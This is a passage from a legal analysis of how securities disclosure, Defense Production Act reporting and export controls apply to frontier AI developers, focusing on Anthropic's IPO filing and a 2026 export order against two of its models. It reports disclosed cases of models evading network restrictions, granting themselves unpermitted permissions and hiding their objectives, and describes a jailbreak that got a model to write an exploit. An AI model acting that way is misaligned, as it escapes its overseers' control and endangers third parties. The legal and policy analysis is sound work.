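Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and said some of this behavior had already happened. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, the company disclosed that observed behaviors included models getting around network restrictions and "granting themselves permissions they had not been given".

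The passages on self-improvement concern Anthropic's use of its models to build their successors. The models write much of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Anthropic added that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

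Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to insure itself against a catastrophe, because the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the loss. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded the new risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate coverage. The comparison works for moderate losses but is less reassuring for a loss too large for all insurers combined.

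Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing plays down existential risk, mentioning it only briefly and in the passive voice. This is fair criticism of the main warning, in which Anthropic reports other people's concerns without saying how likely it considers the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

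SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the existential warning "an unusual type of disclosure" in a television interview on September 29, after the press had obtained a draft. He had not seen one like it. Asianet Newsable's *SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI Risk Disclosures* reports that he left the review to SEC staff, who ask companies questions to get fuller disclosure.

The SEC staff's questions to Anthropic are not yet public, since the agency normally releases such letters at least 20 business days after a review ends. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive drafts for signs of them. The revisions it describes are financial. Anthropic left a table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, then filled it in on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion. Companies also revise drafts for their own reasons,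 so these changes do not prove what the SEC asked.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares began trading on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

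### When a small chance of disaster is material

Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. The test comes from *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), in which a mining company drilled a hole and found remarkably rich copper and zinc ore. Insiders bought shares before the company announced the discovery. They argued that a single hole did not prove there was a mine, but a federal appeals court held that even the possibility of a mine was important enough to be material.

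The Supreme Court applied the same test to merger talks in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), asking whether the missing fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. Basic had publicly denied negotiating a merger that it later completed, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that merger talks can be material before the two sides agree on a price, because a merger is so important to a small company that talks can matter to investors even while the deal is uncertain.

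Suppose Anthropic had a one in 1,000 chance of losing all its value. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Multiplying that value by different probabilities gives the average loss:

| Chance of a total loss | Average loss to shareholders | Average loss per $83 share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 billion | 8 cents |
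| 1 in 100 | $15 billion | 83 cents |
| 1 in 10 | $150 billion | $8.30 |
| 1 in 4 | $375 billion | $20.75 |

Eight cents is trivial next to ordinary market movements. Anthropic's shares fell about $14 between their first trade and the close that day. A developer could therefore argue that a one in 1,000 risk is immaterial, especially since any company has some small chance of collapse.

But materiality depends on more than the average loss. A reasonable investor may care about a small chance of losing everything, and would care more if it came from a specific fault the company knew about. If a secret test showed that the chance was really one in 100, the average loss would rise by $13.5 billion. A court would probably find that result material, particularly for a company that presents itself as careful about safety.

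The table also shows why harm to outsiders counts only so far as it affects investors. If the disaster would do $30 trillion of damage and bankrupt Anthropic, and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $30 billion. Shareholders would bear at most $1.5 billion of that, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. The other 95% falls on people whom securities law does not protect. If nobody could trace the disaster to Anthropic, its shareholders might lose nothing, and the risk could be immaterial however many people the disaster killed.

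Harm to people outside a company becomes material when it may lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic likewise warned investors, for example, that a serious incident at any AI developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

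Human extinction fits this framework worst. It would destroy every other investment too, so an investor who fears it has little financial reason to prefer another company's shares to Anthropic's. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would match the last two rows of the table if the danger were to Anthropic alone.

### Whether the SEC could have stopped the offering

Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused federal regulators of being "asleep at the switch" and called on the SEC to protect investors. She worried about retirement savings and the financial system as well as AI itself. An analyst at Better Markets, which campaigns for financial regulation, warned that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own Anthropic shares within weeks.

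The SEC can delay an offering. Under the U.S. Code, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the SEC allows an earlier date, and an amendment restarts the 20-day period unless the SEC consents to it. If the statement is materially incomplete or inaccurate, the SEC can refuse to let it take effect. It can also issue a stop order if it finds a material falsehood or omission, even after the shares are on sale.

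Once the company corrects the document, the SEC "shall" lift both kinds of order. A company that truthfully discloses that its product might kill millions has nothing to correct. *Unlawful representations* (U.S. Code, 1933) also makes it illegal to tell buyers that an effective registration means the SEC has approved the shares.

The strongest textual argument for a wider power is that the SEC must consider "the public interest" when a company asks for an earlier effective date, so it could try to refuse requests from dangerous businesses. But a company could then wait 20 days, and the SEC would still need a disclosure problem to stop the sale. The power to ban a sale outright would also be new for an agency with no expertise in AI safety, so a court would probably require Congress to have granted it clearly.

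The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* accepts that the SEC cannot block an offering because the business is dangerous. It notes that Congress has at times required railroads and electric utilities to get regulators' approval before issuing securities, and proposes a similar federal license for AI developers. As in the tariff case, those explicit grants of authority support reading the more general law narrowly.

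The article also urged the SEC to withhold an earlier effective date until Anthropic disclosed, among other things, whether its computing contracts would let it pause for safety without penalty. The proposal used existing law well, because the answer affects investors as well as the public. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing may find a long pause very expensive. The SEC could have asked for that information without claiming any power over AI.

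The SEC did not delay the offering. Anthropic priced its shares 16 days after the November 2 amendment, which it could not have done unless the SEC had consented to that amendment or allowed an earlier effective date.

Stopping the offering would not have stopped Anthropic's work either. The Tech Portal reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, before it had sold any shares to the public. It could have kept training models for some time and raised more money privately.

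### Climate risk and accounting controls

The SEC has tried to expand disclosure requirements in other fields. In March 2024 it voted 3–2 to require companies to report material risks from climate change and account for certain costs of severe weather. Many larger companies would also have had to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, if material. Supporters argued that investors needed consistent information to compare companies. Opponents, including a group of Republican-led states, said the SEC was making environmental policy without authority from Congress.

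The SEC's 2022 proposal would have made some companies report emissions from their suppliers and customers, but the final rule dropped that requirement. Lawsuits followed anyway, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month of adopting it. In March 2025, after a change of administration, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. That September, a federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defense. No court has decided whether the rule was lawful, and companies have never had to follow it.

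A rule requiring developers to report every danger their models pose to the public would face the same objection. The SEC would be safer requiring only what is material to investors, as it mostly did in the final climate rule, but it abandoned even that version after its leadership changed. The general duty to disclose material risks remains, and Anthropic's filing shows how much that duty can lead a company to disclose without any rule on AI.

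The other attempt concerned SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers linked to Russia had planted malicious code in its updates, which went to about 18,000 customers in 2020. Federal law requires public companies to keep "internal accounting controls", which must, among other things, limit access to assets. The SEC argued that the company's software and networks were assets, so its poor cybersecurity broke this law.

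In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), District Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument. He read the phrase as covering controls over a company's financial records, in line with its ordinary meaning and the purpose of the 1977 law that introduced it. He pointed out that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds. He also dismissed the claim that SolarWinds had warned investors too weakly about cyberattacks, but let the SEC pursue a claim that the company had misdescribed its security on its website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

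The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to AI. Because a developer's model is among its most valuable assets, the SEC might try to treat a failure to contain it as an accounting violation. A judge who followed Engelmayer would ask whether the failure involved the company's accounts.

### Silence, half-truths and exaggerated claims

A public company must keep reporting to investors, but it need not disclose every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for private plaintiffs to sue companies for staying silent. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type that a United Nations agency was about to restrict in shipping. It did not discuss the restriction with investors. When it later announced that demand for storage had fallen, its shares dropped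 about 41%.

Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to report the threat. The Court unanimously held that failing to make a required disclosure is not by itself fraud under the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b). Investors must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake and either says nothing or admits only to having had dessert.

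If a model escapes from a test network and its developer tells nobody, investors who sue under this rule would need something like an earlier assurance from the company that its containment measures were working. The SEC can still enforce its own reporting requirements. The 1933 Act is stricter about registration statements and makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that the law required it to include.

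A warning can be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over warnings that someone could misuse its users' data, when the company already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic avoided this mistake at least when it described its safeguards, saying that people "have been" able to circumvent them.

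The SEC has also brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had falsely claimed to use clients' data in its AI models. In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI made the app's purchases when contract workers made them by hand.

These cases need no new legal theory. They concern companies that overstated their AI, but the same law covers a company that overstates its safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as promising on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. That promise could matter in such a case, but as in an FTC deception case, investors would need evidence that managers never meant to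 keep it, not just that they broke it.

### What disclosure can still do

The threat of liability gives companies a reason to investigate their own risks before they sell shares. The *Securities Act of 1933* imposes civil liability for false registration statements, and investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The most that buyers could recover under this provision is the shares' total offering price, about $81.3 billion for Anthropic. But a developer can avoid this liability by warning investors fully.

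Whistleblower rules may do more to reveal hidden dangers. An employee whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the SEC. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had used its agreements in this way. The protection depends on a link to securities law, however, so an engineer who reports that a model is dangerous needs a reason to believe that the company has misled investors about the danger.

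Disclosure might also work by raising a riskier developer's cost of capital, if investors paid less for its shares. There is little sign that this happened with Anthropic. The existential warning was public by late September, when investors were still discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, some investors lowered their estimates to $1.5 trillion in October, after Anthropic disclosed financial details. This does not prove that investors ignored the warnings, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them.

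Investors may care more about smaller failures than about existential risk. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) said the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. An agent that deletes a customer's files can cost its developer sales this year, so shareholders have a reason to want the problem fixed.

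Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, expects shareholders to become strong advocates for safety, since accidents and lawsuits can wipe out their investment. The opinion article in Common Dreams instead predicts that millions of new shareholders will resist any attempt to slow AI development. Both pressures are likely, and which is stronger will depend on whether investors care more about gains from growth or losses from an accident. At Anthropic, neither group of shareholders can force a decision. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board.

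In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026), Zhang proposes rules for critical AI safety controls modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. That law requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many companies must also have an auditor check those controls. After *SolarWinds*, the SEC would have trouble imposing such rules for AI safety under the existing wording on accounting controls, so the proposal probably needs an act of Congress.

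*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest proposal, which is to build on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. Under that rule, a public company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data. If a developer's AI agent broke into someone else's servers and left the developer's systems unharmed, the developer might have nothing to report. The SEC could extend the rule to such incidents when they matter to investors, but an agent's escape that harmed only outsiders and cost the developer nothing could still go unreported.

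## The Defense Production Act and export controls applied to frontier models

Securities law requires a developer to disclose a danger only if it matters to investors. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers to report to the government on the models themselves. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 his administration took a far more drastic step under export law, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide.

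### Reports on large training runs

The best-known part of the DPA, Title I, lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of other orders. Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the president obtain the reports, records and testimony needed to administer the Act. This power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used it to survey defense suppliers. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

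Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies building the most capable models. The companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds. The rule would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that California later adopted. It would also have covered clusters with connections of at least 300 gigabits per second that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously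 at that minimum speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Companies would have had to report plans for the next six months, so Commerce would often have learned of a training run before it began.

Commerce tried to tie its rule to the statute's wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presents the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities" in AI research.

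Critics thought this stretched the Act. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that the statutory definition of "national defense" is too narrow to support the order, and that earlier presidents used the Act for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* adds that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defense, and that forcing developers to share test results violates their privacy and property rights.

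The claim that AI might not matter to defense looks weak now that the Pentagon has threatened Anthropic to get wider use of its models. Mercatus has the better argument, because the DPA is mainly about whether industry can supply what the country needs. Asking a company how much computing power it has fits that purpose, but asking whether its chatbot would help a terrorist concerns a danger the industry creates. However, the Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *Morton Salt* would also have helped Commerce, because the rule only demanded information. A court would probably have upheld the duty to report training runs and clusters, and might well have upheld the duty to report safety tests.

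No court had to decide the question, because Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, so a later president could try again if the Act is still in force. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported in early 2026 that the latest extension ran through September of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* examines a bill to revise the Act.

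Even if Commerce had finalized the rule, developers would only have had to tell the government about upcoming training runs and the results of their own tests. Commerce could not have used the rule to stop a dangerous run.

### The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to open its models to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* reports that officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or label the company a supply chain risk. A Lawfare analysis suggested that Hegseth probably had Title I of the Act in mind, and that using it would have been an "enormous escalation" from Biden's request for information. Biden's order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does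 not cover AI. But the Act can cover AI without authorizing every demand, and an order to remove a model's safeguards would be much harder to defend than a request for information.

The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in Washington and California, and the administration was still defending the designation in August. The label governs government procurement, so it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to the public. It is relevant to the export order mainly because it gave Anthropic's supporters a reason to suspect the government's motives. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion in June when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

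### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it now needs an export license. This one required a license before Anthropic could send either model abroad, transfer it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers everyone who is not a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for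 Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* says the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

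The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known.

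Anthropic's later tests support its claim that this demonstration was not alarming, since every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But the tests do not fully resolve the government's concern. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, and a safeguard that fails on a mild request may also fail on a dangerous one.

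Commerce relaxed the order on June 26. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. He did not mention Fable. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

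On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Public access to Fable resumed the next day.

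### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations that BIS issues under it. The Act defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order was lawful only if Anthropic was doing one of these things when it served its users.

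Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and sending a copy to a server in Shanghai would plainly be an export. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly with the weights could be a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on the provider's servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected some of Anthropic's engineers but almost none of its customers.

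To apply export controls to customers, Commerce had to treat use of the model as an export or a release. The main obstacle to that reading is the department's own past positions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

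These opinions resemble the FDA's disclaimers of authority over tobacco, except that Congress never built a separate system of law around BIS's position. BIS had considered remote use and found no export, and Congress then passed the 2018 Act without adding remote access to the definition of an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add it. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power to control remote access today, but a pending bill is weaker evidence than the opinions.

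The definition of "release" raises a similar problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item may not be enough, and "theoretical or potential access" to it is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable sees an answer but learns nothing about the weights, the design or the source code.

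The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly cannot read. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving that person object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user receives less than object code, because the user gets no program to run.

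The government would likely point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. It concludes that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it should not make providing access to a chatbot a release either.

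That comparison is good but imperfect, because a rival may be able to distill valuable skills without recovering the original weights. Distillation could therefore be a bigger practical threat than reverse engineering, but it takes a very large number of replies. That threat might justify requiring a license for foreign customers who send millions of systematic queries, but it is no reason to think a Canadian lawyer's first question would reveal the model.

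Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other items they cover, such as hacking software. If a model's answer shows a foreign user how to build such software, that answer may itself be controlled technology, and the provider has certainly sent it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, had also warned that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information. It added that the existing rules suit single transfers between known parties better than a system that answers anonymous users on demand.

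The output theory is the government's best argument for applying export controls to ordinary users, but Lutnick did not use it. His letter named the two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. It also covered every answer, including recipes and holiday plans. To justify that breadth, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would keep dangerous answers from foreigners, and the filters' reliability was the point in dispute. The Amazon demonstration was also imperfect evidence, because much of it involved finding flaws in code so that someone could fix them, and BIS's controls on hacking technology make exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities.

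### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will use an item or obtain it by diversion. It applies to any item the regulations cover, so BIS did not have to put the models on its control list first. But the order also covered people from other countries, such as British researchers and Canadian programmers.

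The risk of diversion best explains such a broad order. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably identify its users. This inability forced it to shut the models down and made it hard to rule out foreign spies among its customers. The risk could justify checks on foreign accounts, and perhaps a short worldwide suspension while Anthropic set them up. It is a poor reason to lock out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

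The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as telling a person that a license is required. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a Reuters report, cites an expert who said Commerce had never used this power before.

However, the provision applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the statute. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had completed the required interagency review and public notice. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the next month.

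Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different process from license decisions. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not show that anyone had properly identified frontier models as an emerging technology before Lutnick imposed an interim control on them.

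Treasury's sanctions powers would not have solved these problems. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services because IEEPA, the emergency law behind the tariffs, applies to "transactions" as well as exports. But IEEPA's exception for informational materials might exempt a model's answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review also finds a 2019 emergency order on communications technology poorly suited, because it addressed foreign products entering the United States.

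The export regulations have an exception for published software too. That exception probably would not have helped Anthropic much, because the company could not easily argue both that users never received the model and that it had published the model to them.

### The government's best case

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a stronger argument for the government than Lutnick's short letter did. Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is the kind of civilian product with military uses that these laws exist to control. On this argument, if officials believe foreigners can get around the model's safeguards, the cautious course is to stop access at once and debate the technical details afterward.

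Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules. Those letters dealt with particular buyers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, but the statute does not expressly limit how many people a letter may cover.

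The 2018 Act also gives the government some help by defining exports to "include" the listed acts, so the list may not be complete. Commerce could argue that the cloud opinions concerned tools such as accounting or design software, whose owners gave up little by letting foreigners use them. A model that does the work of a skilled hacker gives its user a dangerous capability even if it never leaves the server. The tariff ruling would probably not help a challenger much, since most of the justices would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs.

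This is a good argument for giving Commerce the power, but it is less convincing as a reading of the current rules. BIS wrote its regulations around the transfer of technology and told companies for years that remote use was different from a transfer. BIS had not changed the regulations by June 12, although it could have, and it might have persuaded a court that the Act allowed the change.

On an ordinary reading, a court would probably uphold a control on the weights and reject a control on all foreign use of the chatbot. An order limited to specific dangerous answers would be more likely to survive than the blanket ban. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have covered chatbot access. If he was right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept Fable running, but it would have risked the company on a lawyer's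 reading of an order issued two hours earlier.

### Why the courts may never decide

Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. BIS therefore need not seek public comment before it acts, and challengers cannot ask a court to set aside its decisions as arbitrary.

*Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how little judicial review of export controls remains. FedEx sued because Commerce punished carriers for violations they did not know about, although one part of the Export Control Reform Act required knowledge. FedEx handled about 15 million packages a day and could not inspect them all for restricted goods. In 2018, it had paid $500,000 to settle claims over 53 shipments.

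Commerce argued that the court could not hear FedEx's claim that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Judge John Bates disagreed, because courts can still stop an agency that acts beyond its authority. But the challenger has to show that the agency "patently misconstrues a statute" or breaks a specific command in it. Bates found the Act's penalty section confusing and thought FedEx had a strong argument about part of it. FedEx still lost, because Commerce's reading was not a patent mistake. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2022.

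This standard could deprive an AI developer of much of the benefit of *Loper Bright*. That ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply here. A developer might convince a judge that its interpretation of "release" was better than Commerce's and still lose, because the standard requires a more serious error.

The skipped identification process might be a better ground for a challenge because it involves a specific command, not a debatable definition. Commerce would reply that the military-intelligence rule was enough by itself to support the letter. A developer could also raise constitutional claims, for example that the order restricted speech. But on FedEx's constitutional claim, which concerned only economic burdens, Bates asked only whether the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, and in a national security case they easily were.

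A company could get fuller judicial review by defying the order and defending itself against a prosecution. The judge would then have to decide what counts as an export, and any real doubt about what a criminal law means should favor the defendant. But a willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so few executives would take that risk.

The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had used Fable to develop and run its software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order directly affected them. Legion sued in Washington on June 23 and said it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) lists its claims that the order exceeded the export statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. That last claim would probably have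 failed under the FedEx ruling.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

If Legion had continued the case, the government would have argued that it was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for a court to settle. But a defendant cannot always end a case by stopping the disputed conduct, especially if it remains free to start again. Courts may also hear disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to affect the same plaintiff again. An 18-day order is certainly too short to litigate, but Legion would have found it harder to show that Commerce would probably cut off its programmers a second time.

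Anthropic had a stronger interest in suing but did not sue. It was negotiating with Commerce almost daily and wanted its models back, and a lawsuit would have taken longer than the talks. Other developers will probably make the same choice. Commerce could then issue one order after another and lift each in return for promises, without a judge ever deciding whether it had the power to issue them.

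### A voluntary framework and a threat

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how it works. The National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. They may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

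The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's letter did not formally break this promise, because he relied on the export statute, not the executive order. The disclaimer therefore gave developers much less protection than it seemed to.

OpenAI was the first company affected. On June 26, the day of the partial Mythos release, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and said the government had asked for the limit. He accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". By July 8 the administration had cleared a wide release.

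Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as effectively a licensing regime, in which the government sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. It argues that the order against Anthropic serves as a warning to everyone else to cooperate. The paper also raises the concern that a president could use this control to favor friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. It adds that the reporting duties Trump abolished in 2025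 were small by comparison.

Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from officials. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

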